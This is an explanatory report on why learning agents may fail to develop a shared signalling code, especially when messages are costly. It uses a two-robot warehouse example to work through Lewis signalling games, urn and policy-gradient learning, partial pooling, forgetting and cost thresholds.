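# Why costly communication can fail to emerge between learning agents with no shared code

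## What must two agents learn before a signal can mean anything?

Emergent communication is the study of how agents, which can be animals, people or computer programs, come to share signals that nobody taught them. One agent, the speaker, knows something that another agent, the listener, needs, and both would gain if the speaker could pass it on. At first, no signal means anything to either of them, so the speaker has to learn what to send while the listener learns how to respond. If sending or receiving is also costly, the agents bear that cost before the signals are of any use, and they may stop signalling before they have a code.

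Two robots work in a warehouse where deliveries arrive equally often at a north door and a south door. The first robot can see which door a delivery is at. The second can't, but it has to drive there. The first robot has a lamp that can flash red or blue, but neither color has a preprogrammed meaning. Both robots score 1 if the second drives to the correct door and 0 otherwise.

Two people who already share a language can agree in advance on what a signal will mean. Paul Revere's lantern code ("one if by land, two if by sea") worked this way, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) note in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* that the philosopher David Lewis started from this case in his 1969 book *Convention*. A first language can't begin this way, because the parties would need a language to make the agreement. Bertrand Russell mocked the idea of "hitherto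 speechless elders" agreeing to call a cow a cow (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). Lewis replied that a convention doesn't need an agreement, only a recurring problem with several equally good solutions and people who have no reason to leave the solution already in use.

### The Lewis signalling game

Lewis's model, now known as the Lewis signalling game, has sets of states, signals and actions. In each round, as Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018) describe it in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, the speaker observes the state and sends a signal. The listener, who sees the signal but not the state, picks an action, and both receive a payoff that depends on the state and the action. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) formally defines the speaker as a function from states to probabilities of sending each signal, and the listener as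 a function from signals to probabilities of taking each action. Together, the two functions make up a protocol, or code.

A pure rule involves no randomness. With two states, two signals and two actions, each agent has four pure rules. The table, based on the one in Huttegger's *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (2007), shows the average payoff for every pairing.

| | L1: red → drive north, blue → drive south | L2: red → drive south, blue → drive north | L3: always drive north | L4: always drive south |
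|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S1:** north → red, south → blue | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **S2:** north → blue, south → red | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **S3:** always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **S4:** always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairings, S1 with L1 and S2 with L2, score 1 every time. Lewis calls such a pairing a signalling system, in which every state has its own signal and every signal gets the right action. With S1 and L2, the lamp identifies the door perfectly and the second robot attends to it perfectly, but the robot always drives to the wrong door because the two rules don't match, even though neither is defective.

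A pairing is an equilibrium if neither agent can gain by changing its own rule while the other's stays the same. Six of the sixteen pairings are equilibria: the two signalling systems and the four combinations of a constant speaker (S3 or S4) with a constant listener (L3 or L4). An equilibrium is strict if any change by one agent alone makes that agent worse off, and only the signalling systems are strict. If a robot switches from S1 while its partner still uses L1, its payoff drops from 1 to ½ or 0. Huttegger shows that the strict equilibria are exactly the signalling systems for any number of states, provided there are as many signals and actions as states.

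Nothing in the table favours one signalling system over the other, so it is hard to say how two agents would settle on either. Lewis thought that one option often stands out. To warn others of quicksand, for instance, you might leave a scarecrow in it, sunk to the chest. Huttegger objects that this works only on people who already take a scarecrow to stand for a person, so the example assumes some of the meaning it is supposed to explain. Salience may well be how some codes start, but it can't be the full explanation. A similar objection applies to *From Signals to Structure* (2026), where the players are large language models. Their signals start out arbitrary, but the models already encode a great deal of knowledge about the objects they are signalling about.

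### Each rule gets its value from the other

Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, call the difficulty of starting to communicate a chicken-and-egg problem and derive it from each agent's side. The listener wants the action with the highest expected payoff given the signal. But an untrained speaker sends signals at random, so a red flash doesn't change the probability of any state and gives the listener no reason to prefer one door. The speaker wants the signal that leads to the best action, but an untrained listener picks actions at random whatever it sees, so every signal has the same expected payoff for the speaker.

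The two-robot case lets us put numbers on this. Let pN be the chance that the speaker flashes red when the delivery is at the north door, and pS the chance that it flashes red when the delivery is at the south door. Let qR be the chance that the listener drives north after red, and qB the chance that it drives north after blue. (Four probabilities of this kind also describe the agents in Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*.) Only two differences matter:

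- D = pN − pS, how differently the speaker signals in the two states
- E = qR − qB, how differently the listener responds to the two signals

Averaging over the two doors gives

expected payoff = ½ + ½ × D × E.

The differences D and E each range from −1 to 1. The agents have a signalling system when D = E = 1 or D = E = −1, and they are most mismatched when one difference is 1 and the other is −1. The difficulty arises because success depends on the product of D and E. If either is zero, no value of the other improves on a coin toss. This is the simplest case of the joint exploration problem, in which one agent's experiment helps only if the other agent happens to be making a matching one.

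### Free channels and costly ones

Cheap talk is non-binding communication that is free to send and receive. The lamp is cheap talk if flashing it and watching it are both free. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that every equilibrium of the game without a lamp remains an equilibrium when the lamp is added, because the signals don't enter the payoffs. The robots can still play any of these equilibria by ignoring the lamp.

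That outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which the signals carry no information, the listener ignores them, and neither agent gains by changing alone. Examples include the four constant pairings in the table and a speaker that flashes at random paired with a listener that always drives north. Babbling is never strict, since a speaker facing L3 could switch from S3 to S1 and lose nothing. The listener could then gain by paying attention.

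In costly communication, the speaker, the listener or both give something up, whether or not the message succeeds. They may incur a direct penalty. In the model of Lőrincz and colleagues, the speaker is penalized each time it sends a message and the listener each time it listens. They may also lose an opportunity. One kind of listener in *Over-communicate no more* (2022) has to choose at each step between moving and asking for a message. In Cope and McBurney's model, the speaker earns a fixed reward for doing anything other than signalling, so it forgoes that reward when it signals.

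When sending and listening are costly, agents can also fail to communicate by settling into a silent equilibrium, where the speaker doesn't send, the listener doesn't listen, and neither gains by changing alone. Suppose flashing the lamp drains the first robot's battery and watching for it slows the second robot down. If only the first robot changes, it drains its battery on flashes that nobody sees. If only the second changes, it slows down to watch a dark lamp. Under babbling, a robot lost nothing by experimenting alone, but here it ends up worse off, which is why costs can keep communication from emerging.

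### One step of learning, by hand

The robots could change their rules through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards. Freeborn describes a simple version with urns. The speaker has one urn for each state, holding balls marked with signals, and the listener has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked with actions. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success each adds another ball of the kind it drew.

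Policy gradient, a different learning rule and the usual starting point for larger systems, shifts an agent's action probabilities in the direction that raises its expected reward. The delivery is at the north door half the time, and if the speaker flashes red there instead of blue, the chance of a correct drive rises by E. So the slope of the payoff is E/2 with respect to pN and −E/2 with respect to pS. By the same reasoning, the listener's slopes are D/2 for qR and −D/2 for qB.

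The robots start with slight, accidental biases. The values pN = 0.55 and pS = 0.45 give D = 0.10, and qR = 0.52 and qB = 0.48 give E = 0.04. The expected payoff is 0.502. Each robot then moves by 0.1 times its slope.

- The speaker's slope is 0.02, so pN rises to 0.552 and pS falls to 0.448. D is now 0.104.
- The listener's slope is 0.05, so qR rises to 0.525 and qB falls to 0.475. E is now 0.05.
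- The expected payoff is now 0.5026.

That is a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point. After ten updates, the robots still meet only about 51.6 per cent of deliveries. Learning then speeds up, because a larger D steepens the listener's slope and a larger E steepens the speaker's. Both differences reach 1 by the twenty-eighth update. If the listener had already used L1 and never changed, the same speaker would have needed nine updates.

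Real learners face a harder problem because they don't know the slopes and must estimate them from rewards. Lőrincz and colleagues use a one-line rule that shifts the agent towards the action it just took, in proportion to the reward. If, at the start, the speaker flashed red for a hundred north-door deliveries and blue for another hundred, it could expect 52 successes with red and 48 with blue. But each count typically varies by about five by chance, so the speaker would need many more than two hundred deliveries to be confident that red works better.

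Both robots in the example are independent learners: each adjusts its behaviour from its own experience and treats the other as part of the surroundings. Garrido-Merchán notes that this treatment is correct only when the partner is not learning too. By the time a speaker has gathered evidence about how a learning listener responds to red, the listener has changed.

### Existence, equilibrium and arrival

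Three separate questions about a protocol are easy to confuse: whether a good one exists, whether it is an equilibrium, and whether learners will reach it.

For the two robots, a code raises the payoff from ½ to 1. The code is also an equilibrium, but so is babbling, so being an equilibrium doesn't single out the code. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a training run that ends with an unused channel has converged to an equilibrium of its game, and that the remedy is to steer the agents towards a different equilibrium, which a bigger channel won't do. I think this is correct, and it means that a failure to communicate is not necessarily a failure of the learning algorithm.

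The third question is about dynamics and can't be answered from the payoff table. Huttegger draws a related distinction between how a population keeps a convention and how it first acquires one. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning reaches it. In the worked example, with starting probabilities near one half, the robots end with red meaning north if D + E is positive and red meaning south if it is negative. A speaker at D = 0.10 and a listener at E = −0.04 begin with opposite leanings, and the listener's reverses because it is weaker. The robots settle into babbling only if the two leanings cancel exactly.

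Strictness affects whether learners reach an equilibrium as well as whether they stay there. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) ran four standard learning algorithms on small signalling games in which the speaker's payoff could depend on the signal as well as on the action. All four reliably reached the equilibrium when it was unique and strict. When the only equilibrium involved randomising, three failed and the fourth succeeded only some of the time. The paper's main theorem concerns equilibria in which every signal is used. It implies that two families of learning rules converge to a strict equilibrium in which each state has its own signal, provided the learners start close enough to it. Agents with no shared code start far away, so the theorem supports the stability of an established code but doesn't show whether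 agents will develop one.

Limited evidence suggests that whether agents learn to signal depends on which of them is learning and on whether messages are costly. When messages are free and there are two equally likely states, simple reinforcement learners reach a signalling system, a result that Hu and colleagues take as their starting point. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) found that, when agents have the same preferences, a learning speaker can also stop babbling if the listener always responds in the best way to the speaker's current rule. When communication was costly, the learners in *The Signaler-Responder Game* (2024) settled on it only if speaker and listener each gained more than their own costs.

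The robots also have an advantage over many real agents because neither has any reason to mislead the other. The rest of this report assumes that speaker and listener have common interests, except where it discusses conflicts between them.

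## Do agents always find a shared code when messages are free?

If the two doors are equally busy and the robots learn by the urn rule, they find a code with probability 1. If there is a third door, or one door is busier than the other, some pairs of robots settle permanently on something worse, even though it costs nothing to flash the lamp or watch it.

### Five rounds with the urns

In urn learning, or Roth–Erev reinforcement, an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the reward that option has earned so far. Hu and colleagues study this rule because learners only have to remember what worked and don't need to know that they are playing a communication game.

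The speaker's north and south urns each start with one red ball and one blue ball, and the listener's red and blue urns each start with one "north" ball and one "south" ball. As before, after a correct drive, each robot puts back the ball it drew and adds another of the same kind. After a wrong drive, it only puts the ball back.

Here is how five rounds might go. The last column gives the chance that the next drive will be correct.

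| Round | Delivery, flash, drive | North urn (red, blue) | South urn (red, blue) | Red urn (north, south) | Blue urn (north, south) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | north, red, north | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 2 | south, red, north | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.514 |
| 3 | south, blue, south | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.556 |
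| 4 | north, red, north | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.587 |
| 5 | north, blue, north | 3, 2 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.533 |

The robots succeeded in round 5 through a lucky drive, but this set them back. They had been moving towards "red means north", and the success rewarded them for using blue. The urn rule reinforces successes that weaken the emerging code as well as those that strengthen it.

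The two robots' urns always hold matching numbers. When a red ball goes into the north urn, a "north" ball goes into the red urn, so four counts describe both agents. Write NR for the number of red balls in the north urn, NB for the blue balls there, and SR and SB for the red and blue balls in the south urn. The differences D (for the speaker) and E (for the listener) are then

D = Q ÷ [(NR + NB) × (SR + SB)]

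E = Q ÷ [(NR + SR) × (NB + SB)]

where Q = NR × SB − NB × SR.

Since D and E have the same numerator, they always have the same sign. Unlike the policy-gradient learners, urn learners that start with one ball of each kind can't have opposite leanings, because every success moves both leanings in the same direction.

### Why babbling doesn't last

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that with two equally likely states, the share of successful rounds approaches 1 with probability 1. Each of the two possible codes emerges half the time. Changing the urns' starting contents changes the odds between the two codes, but the share of successful rounds still approaches 1 as long as every urn starts with some balls of each kind.

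Babbling corresponds to Q = 0, and the first round of the example shows why the robots don't stay there. After that round, three of the speaker's five balls, or 60 per cent, fit the code "red means north": two red balls in the north urn and one blue ball in the south urn. In the next round, the robots have a 0.347 chance of a success that adds another such ball and a 0.167 chance of a success that adds a ball for the opposite code. About 68 per cent of new balls are therefore expected to fit the leading code, which is more than its current share, so its share tends to grow.

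This holds for any ball counts. Argiento and colleagues show that the expected change in Q, measured in proportions of balls, has the same sign as Q until the agents reach a signalling system. If door and colour are slightly correlated, the listener gains by responding to the colour, and if the listener responds even slightly, the speaker gains by strengthening the correlation. If Q is exactly zero, the next success makes it positive or negative.

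The proof is difficult because each new ball has less effect as the urns fill up, so the chance nudges away from babbling shrink, as does the force that amplifies them. The proof has to show that the nudges stay large enough to prevent the process from settling at Q = 0. The trickiest cases were those where a signal almost drops out of use.

Agents that find a shared code with probability 1 may still take a long time to do so. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran this game 1,000 times for a million rounds each. The success rate was typically above 99.9 per cent, but in three runs it was still below 80 per cent. Those three pairs also found a shared code when Barrett let them continue.

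### Three or more states

The next example adds a third door, east, and a third lamp colour, green. The table shows the speaker's ball counts at the end of one of Barrett's million-round runs, with his states and signals renamed as doors and colours. Each row gives the speaker's rule for one door, and each column gives the listener's rule for one colour.

| Delivery at | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
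| **North** | 186,293 | 3 | 146,829 |
| **South** | 1 | 206,214 | 1 |
| **East** | 2 | 126,805 | 1 |

The speaker uses two colours for north and only blue for both south and east. After blue, the listener drives south 62 per cent of the time and east 38 per cent. It always gets north right and gets the other two right half the time on average, so it succeeds two-thirds of the time. This is partial pooling, in which some states share a signal and only part of the information gets through.

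Green would be more useful if it meant east, but neither robot can make that change alone. If only the speaker switches, the listener drives north for an east delivery, and if only the listener switches, it drives east for a north delivery. Both would have to switch in the same round, which happens about once in 56 billion rounds with these ball counts. Even then, the success would add only one ball to urns that hold more than 100,000. This is the same joint exploration problem as before, but between agents who already communicate fairly well.

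A larger change by one agent makes the pair less successful. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) describes a pair like this one whose mixed choices are all fifty-fifty. If the speaker starts using a separate signal for each state while the listener doesn't change, the success rate falls from two-thirds to a half.

Argiento and colleagues had seen such outcomes in simulations with three states but left open whether they could last, since urn learning is slow and the runs might have been unfinished. Hu and colleagues proved that they can. For any number of states and signals, the expected payoff rises on average and converges, but it may converge to a value below its maximum. A state may end up with several signals (synonyms), or a signal with several states (a bottleneck), as long as no link between a state and a signal belongs to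 both a synonym and a bottleneck. Every arrangement of this kind that leaves no state or signal unused has a positive probability of being the final one.

The success rate in such an arrangement is the number of groups of linked states and signals divided by the number of states. The three-door example has two groups, one with north, red and green and the other with south, east and blue, so its success rate is two-thirds.

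Barrett's simulations show how often this happens. He ran each game 1,000 times for a million rounds.

| Number of states, signals and actions | Runs that failed to reach a signalling system | Typical success rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | about 2/3 |
| 4 | 21.9% | about 3/4 |
| 8 | 59.4% | mostly between 3/4 and 7/8 |

More time helps only some of these pairs. With four states, the failure rate fell from 32 per cent after 10,000 rounds to 22 per cent after a million, then stayed near that level, with 19 of 100 runs still stuck after a hundred million rounds.

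Failures are typically mild. In the eight-state game, most of the failed pairs seem to have ended up only one group short of a full code. Barrett never saw a success rate settle below one-half and conjectured that none would whenever there are at least as many signals as states, but a later theorem by Hu and colleagues implies that lower rates are possible. With eight doors, for example, the speaker might use seven colours for one door and the eighth for all the others, which makes two groups and a success rate of a quarter. This outcome has a positive but evidently tiny probability.

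Agents fail much less often when they have more signals than states. In a smaller set of 200 runs per game, Barrett found that a fourth signal cut the failure rate with three states from 12 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and a fifth cut it to zero. With more signals, there is a better chance that one becomes attached to the neglected state. A bigger channel therefore protects against partial pooling, though it does not cure babbling, as Garrido-Merchán argued.

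Evolving populations can fall into the same traps. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which a rule becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, worked out exactly which imperfect codes can trap a population. The three-door code is one of them, but speakers do no worse if they gradually give up green, and listeners do no worse if they gradually stop driving east after blue. If both happen, a speaker can flash green for east and a listener can answer green with east without either doing worse, and the population can escape. This is why Huttegger concluded that partial communication can evolve but that random drift can undo it, whereas a signalling system withstands both selection and drift.

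### When one state is more likely

With two doors, if 80 per cent of deliveries arrive at the north door, a listener that ignores the lamp and always drives north is right 80 per cent of the time. A perfect code can then add only 20 percentage points, compared with 50 when the doors are equally busy.

Suppose that the speaker tends to flash blue for south. After a blue flash, the listener should drive south only if

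0.2 × (chance of blue when the delivery is south) > 0.8 × (chance of blue when it is north).

The listener can therefore profit from responding to blue only if blue is more than four times as likely for a south delivery as for a north one. When the doors are equally busy, the ratio only has to exceed one, so the listener can profit from any correlation, which allowed a single lucky round to start a code.

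A speaker that flashes blue for 60 per cent of south deliveries and 20 per cent of north deliveries has a ratio of three. A blue flash then raises the chance of a south delivery from 20 to 43 per cent, but north is still the better guess, so the listener does best to ignore the flash. If the speaker improves and flashes blue for 70 per cent of south deliveries, the chance after a blue flash rises to 47 per cent. The listener still drives north, the success rate is still 80 per cent, and the speaker gains nothing from the improvement. (Eccles and colleagues noted the same threshold in deep learning agents.) The signals carry information, so this isn't quite a babbling equilibrium.

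The threshold is four when every correct drive is worth the same. If a correct drive to the south door were worth four times as much, the threshold would be one again. For this reason, *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) combines a state's probability and importance into a single weight.

The threshold leaves a lot of room for failure. If a speaker is equally reliable for both doors and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, ignoring it is an equilibrium for any reliability between 20 and 80 per cent. A lamp that shows the matching colour for four deliveries out of five is therefore still not worth watching. Huttegger proved that a sizeable set of starting points leads to this outcome under the replicator dynamics. Jäger likewise found that a positive share of starting points leads to suboptimal outcomes in games where signals also differ in cost.

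#### Best response and gradual learning

The threshold's effect depends on the learner. A listener that always plays its exact best response ignores the lamp completely at a ratio of 3.9 and follows it completely at 4.1. With this listener, E is zero below the threshold, so the speaker has no reason to change and the pair is stuck.

A gradual learner doesn't switch off like this. If the speaker with the ratio of three is paired with a listener that drives north 60 per cent of the time after red and 40 per cent after blue, E is 0.2, so the speaker still earns something by being clearer. With policy gradient, the listener's slope for driving north after blue is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04, which is positive, so the listener starts to disregard blue, but slowly. The speaker's slope for flashing red at the north door is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, four times as steep. If both move by 0.1 times their slopes,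 as in the earlier example, the speaker's ratio goes from 3 to 3.3, then 3.7, then 4.4. After three updates the signal is worth following, and the listener's slope changes sign.

For gradual learners, then, the threshold determines which way the listener is moving, and the outcome depends on whether the speaker becomes clear enough before the listener stops responding. The same is true of urn learners, but they start at a disadvantage. With one ball of each kind in every urn, the first round is four times as likely to add a "north" ball to the listener's urns as a "south" ball, whatever the colour, so the listener gets into the habit of driving north before the colours mean anything.

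Simulations suggest that urn learners sometimes fail to find a shared code. Argiento and colleagues report that, even with two states and two signals, the listener can end up always choosing the more likely state, but they had not proved this. Barrett varied the probabilities in the three-state game and ran each version 100 times.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that reached a signalling system | Where the other runs ended |
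|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92 | 8 at a success rate of 2/3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69 | 31 at 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42 | 58 at 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12 | 80 at 0.8, 8 at 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0 | 63 at 0.9, 37 at 0.8 |

Barrett observes that his learners always did better than chance, but a listener can do that while ignoring the signals, by always guessing the most common state. In the last row, that would score 0.8, so 37 of the 100 pairs got no benefit from communicating. The other 63 learned to tell one of the rare states apart from the common one, but didn't learn to identify the other rare state. In the row above, the eight pairs at 0.6 also got no benefit.

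People seem to struggle in the same cases. In *David Lewis in the Lab* (Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015), small groups playing signalling games quickly developed conventions in the simple version. They were less likely to develop clear ones when there were more than two states or when some states were more likely than others.

### Does it help to forget?

An urn learner never loses a ball, so the balls it gains from early successes with a poor code keep affecting its choices. One remedy is to remove balls after a failure. Barrett tried several removal rates, always leaving at least one ball of each kind. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a good code, defined as one with a success rate above 80 per cent with four states and above 87.5 per cent with eight.

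| Balls added after a success / removed after a failure | 4 states | 8 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 / 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 / 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |

A penalty as large as the reward works best with four states but very badly with eight. Untrained agents with eight states fail seven times for every success, so the penalties erase what they have learned before a code can form. With four states they fail only three times for every success, but even then, removing two balls for every one added lowered the figure to 76 per cent.

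Randomly changing the ball counts can also free a stuck pair. Barrett multiplied every count after each round by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With three, four and eight states, all 100 runs of each game then approached perfect success within a million rounds. Factors between 0.95 and 1.05 also worked, but more slowly. They left 17 per cent of four-state runs below an 80 per cent success rate after 300,000 rounds, and none after ten million. Adding noise to the speaker's signals didn't help. A garbled signal might produce a lucky success, but the one ball this adds barely changes an urn that holds a hundred thousand. Barrett concluded that the random changes have to be about as large as the accumulated weights.

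Forgetting also helps when the states are not equally likely. Barrett and Zollman used a learning rule from psychology in which stored weights fade by a fixed fraction at each update and the learner judges each reward against what it has come to expect. They set the state probabilities at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, where plain urn learning never produced a signalling system. When the weights faded by 0.1 per cent at each update, 36 per cent of runs ended with a success rate below 93 per cent. At 1 per cent, none of 1,000 runs did, and the average success rate was 98.6 per cent. Stronger forgetting lowered the average, to 96.4 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent and 93.7 per cent at 30 per cent, because the agents were forgetting the good code too. This rule differs from urn learning in more than its forgetting, so it is fairer to compare the different rates with each other than with urn learning.

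At the extreme, an agent remembers only its last success in each situation. Under this rule, called win-stay/lose-randomize, it repeats whatever worked last time in the same situation and picks at random after a failure. Barrett and Zollman proved that the rule reaches a signalling system with probability 1 for any number of states, however likely each state is, as long as there are as many signals and actions as states. If two doors share a colour, the listener must get one of them wrong, and after that failure the speaker may pick an unused colour. Once every door has its own colour, the listener can correct its remaining mistakes one at a time. The agents settle permanently only on a perfect code, because any other code sometimes fails and makes them pick at random again.

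The random choice is essential. If both robots instead switch to the other option after each failure, two-state pairs that start without a code keep cycling without finding one, because the speaker and the listener both correct the same mistake. Even with the random choice, a single misread flash can make both robots abandon a working code, and the new failures can take them further from it. The same error would barely affect urn learners, because they have long memories. Win-stay/lose-randomize therefore avoids the four-to-one threshold only where mistakes are very rare.

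Some agents can look for a better partner when communication fails. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2022), 100 reinforcement learners chose whom to visit as well as how to signal. In 1,000 runs with two states, no agent ended up mainly using a rule that ignored the state or the signal. With three states, about 1 per cent of agents ended up pooling. These learners had an easier task than the robots because they reinforced complete rules and received the average payoff of a pairing, which removes much of the luck from each round.

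In evolving populations, mutation plays the part of forgetting. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015) proves that, with three equally likely states, small mutation rates make every resting point unstable except those close to a signalling system. With two unequal states, mutation isn't always enough, and it matters who mutates. Hofbauer and Huttegger found that a stable state without useful communication survives if the listeners' mutation rate divided by the speakers' is less than

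2(2p − 1)² ÷ (1 − 2p + 2p²),

where p is the weight of the more important state. The critical ratio is 0.15 when p is 0.6 and 1.06 when p is 0.8, and it approaches 2 as p approaches 1. Above it, their simulations suggest, almost every starting point leads to a near-perfect code.

Mutation among the speakers makes their signals less reliable and so easier to ignore, while mutation among the listeners keeps some of them responding, so speakers who signal clearly still get some reward. In Hofbauer and Huttegger's example, a listening species with much longer generations than the signalling species may adapt too slowly for a code to form. With doors at 0.8 and 0.2, the listeners have to experiment slightly more often than the speakers for a code to form.

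## Why can a cost stop communication that would benefit both agents?

When sending or listening has a cost, two agents may stop communicating before they learn what the signals mean, even if the benefit of a finished code would be several times that cost. Without the cost, two robots signaling with a lamp could keep exchanging useless messages until they developed a code, because those messages would do them no harm.

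Lőrincz and colleagues set out the problem in 2006 with a two-state model whose payoffs and learning rates fit on a few lines.

### Payoffs and learning rates

In the model, the speaker can flash red, flash blue or leave the lamp dark. It flashes with probability a and loses cA each time. The listener watches the lamp with probability b and loses cB each time, even if the lamp stays dark. Both robots get +1 if the listener drives to the right door and −1 if it drives to the wrong one. If the speaker doesn't flash or the listener doesn't watch, the listener picks a door at random, which is worth 0 on average.

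D and E mean what they did before, except that they now describe how the robots signal and respond in the rounds when they do communicate. (In the paper's notation, D = p1 − p2 and E = qX − qY.) In those rounds the chance of a correct drive is ½ + ½DE, and the chance of a wrong one is ½ − ½DE. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average reward is the difference between the two, which is DE. The speaker sends and the listener watches in a share ab of all rounds, so

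speaker's payoff = abDE − a × cA

listener's payoff = abDE − b × cB.

The paper's payoff formulas have 2abDE instead of abDE. The calculations below omit the 2 because it conflicts with the stated rewards and with the paper's text, which gives DE as the reward when both agents communicate.

With a perfect code and constant communication, the speaker earns 1 − cA and the listener earns 1 − cB. If they stay silent, both earn 0. Both robots therefore benefit from a perfect code at any cost below 1.

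Under policy gradient, the slopes of these payoffs give the rates of change:

| Quantity | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| a, how often the speaker sends | bDE − cA |
| b, how often the listener watches | aDE − cB |
| D, how clearly the speaker signals | 2abE |
| E, how clearly the listener responds | 2abD |

The last two rows contain a factor of 2 because the speaker raises its chance of flashing red at one door at the rate abE and lowers it at the other door at the same rate, so the difference between the two chances grows at twice that rate.

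The speaker learns to send more often only if the benefit of a message, bDE, exceeds its cost. D and E improve only in rounds when the speaker sends and the listener watches, which is why their rates of change both contain ab. The robots therefore have to keep communicating even while the cost is higher than the benefit, until bDE grows large enough to exceed it.

### Why the listener stops listening

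Lőrincz and colleagues started their simulated robots at a = b = 0.75 and drew the four signalling and response probabilities at random between 0.4 and 0.6. Two such draws differ by 1/15 on average, so D = E = 1/15 is a convenient starting point for a hand calculation.

At that point, the listener gains 0.75 × 1/15 × 1/15, or about 0.0033, per round from watching the lamp. If watching costs 0.10, the cost is thirty times the benefit, and the listener does better by watching less.

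The listener can't fix this by responding better. Even if it responded perfectly to the speaker's slight leaning (E = 1), watching would gain it 0.75 × 1/15 = 0.05, half the cost of watching. The speaker is in the same position, so each robot is right to cut back given what its partner is doing.

A learner that has to estimate these quantities from experience will also notice the cost much sooner than the benefit. Since the rewards are +1 and −1, the average reward over n rounds varies by chance by about 1/√n. This variation falls to 0.10, the size of the cost, after a hundred rounds, but takes about 90,000 rounds to fall to 0.0033, the size of the benefit.

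The listener's slope also omits a future benefit of watching. When the listener watches, the speaker's experiments have consequences, so the speaker can learn to signal more clearly, which would make watching worthwhile later. A policy-gradient listener gives no weight to this benefit because the slope measures the payoff with D held fixed. The speaker likewise gives no weight to what the listener can learn from its messages.

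The difficulty disappears if only one robot has to learn. Suppose the listener already follows a fixed code and always watches. The speaker's slopes are then D − cA for sending and 2a for D. If a starts at 0.75 and D at 1/15, D reaches 1 before the speaker stops sending, at any cost below 1. Lőrincz and colleagues likewise write that an agent that isn't learning acts as a teacher for one that is.

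### A race between the code and the cost

When both robots learn, D and E reinforce each other, as they do when messages are free. But a and b fall because the cost still exceeds the benefit, and their fall slows the growth of D and E. The outcome depends on whether the benefit of using the code comes to exceed the cost before the robots stop using the lamp.

The table follows two pairs of robots that differ only in their cost. Each update changes every quantity by its rate times 0.05, the paper's step size, and every quantity stays between 0 and 1. The two robots in each pair have the same cost and starting values, so a equals b and D equals E throughout.

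| Updates | Cost 0.10: a and b | D and E | Payoff to each | Cost 0.20: a and b | D and E | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.75 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.07 |
| 60 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

For the pair with a message cost of 0.10, the cost of a message exceeds its benefit until the forty-second update. The benefit then becomes larger, so a and b stop falling. The robots have a perfect code by the sixty-fourth update and use it in every round by the sixty-ninth.

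The pair with a message cost of 0.20 is only slightly behind after twenty updates, but it is communicating less often, so its code improves more slowly from then on. It stops communicating at the eighty-first update. By then D and E are more than four times as large as at the start, but even at D = E = 0.30, a message the listener is certain to see is worth 0.09, less than half its cost.

The failing pair's payoff rises steadily from −0.15 to 0 because each robot wastes less on messages. An engineer who looked only at the reward curve would see this improvement, but not that a finished code would have earned each robot 0.80 per delivery.

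The boundary between the two outcomes is a cost of about 0.154 per robot. A slightly higher cost leads to silence from this starting point, even though a code would still leave each robot with about 0.85 after subtracting the cost.

#### How much the robots can learn before they stop

A rough calculation shows why doubling the cost makes so much difference. While D and E are small, the benefit of a message is negligible and a falls in a straight line from 0.75 to 0. Adding up the growth in D over that time gives

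growth factor = exp(0.28 ÷ cost).

At a cost of 0.10, D and E can grow about 17-fold before the robots go silent, more than the 15-fold they need to get from 1/15 to 1. At a cost of 0.20, they can grow only about fourfold, to 0.27, which is close to the 0.30 in the full calculation. How much the robots can learn before they go silent is therefore very sensitive to the cost.

The 0.28 in the formula is two-thirds of the cube of the starting value of a, so the outcome depends heavily on how often the robots communicate at first. If they began by sending and watching in every round, the figure would be 0.67, and the pair with a cost of 0.20 would have reached a code. Learning the code faster would also help. If D and E learned twice as fast while a and b kept their current speed, the exponent would double.

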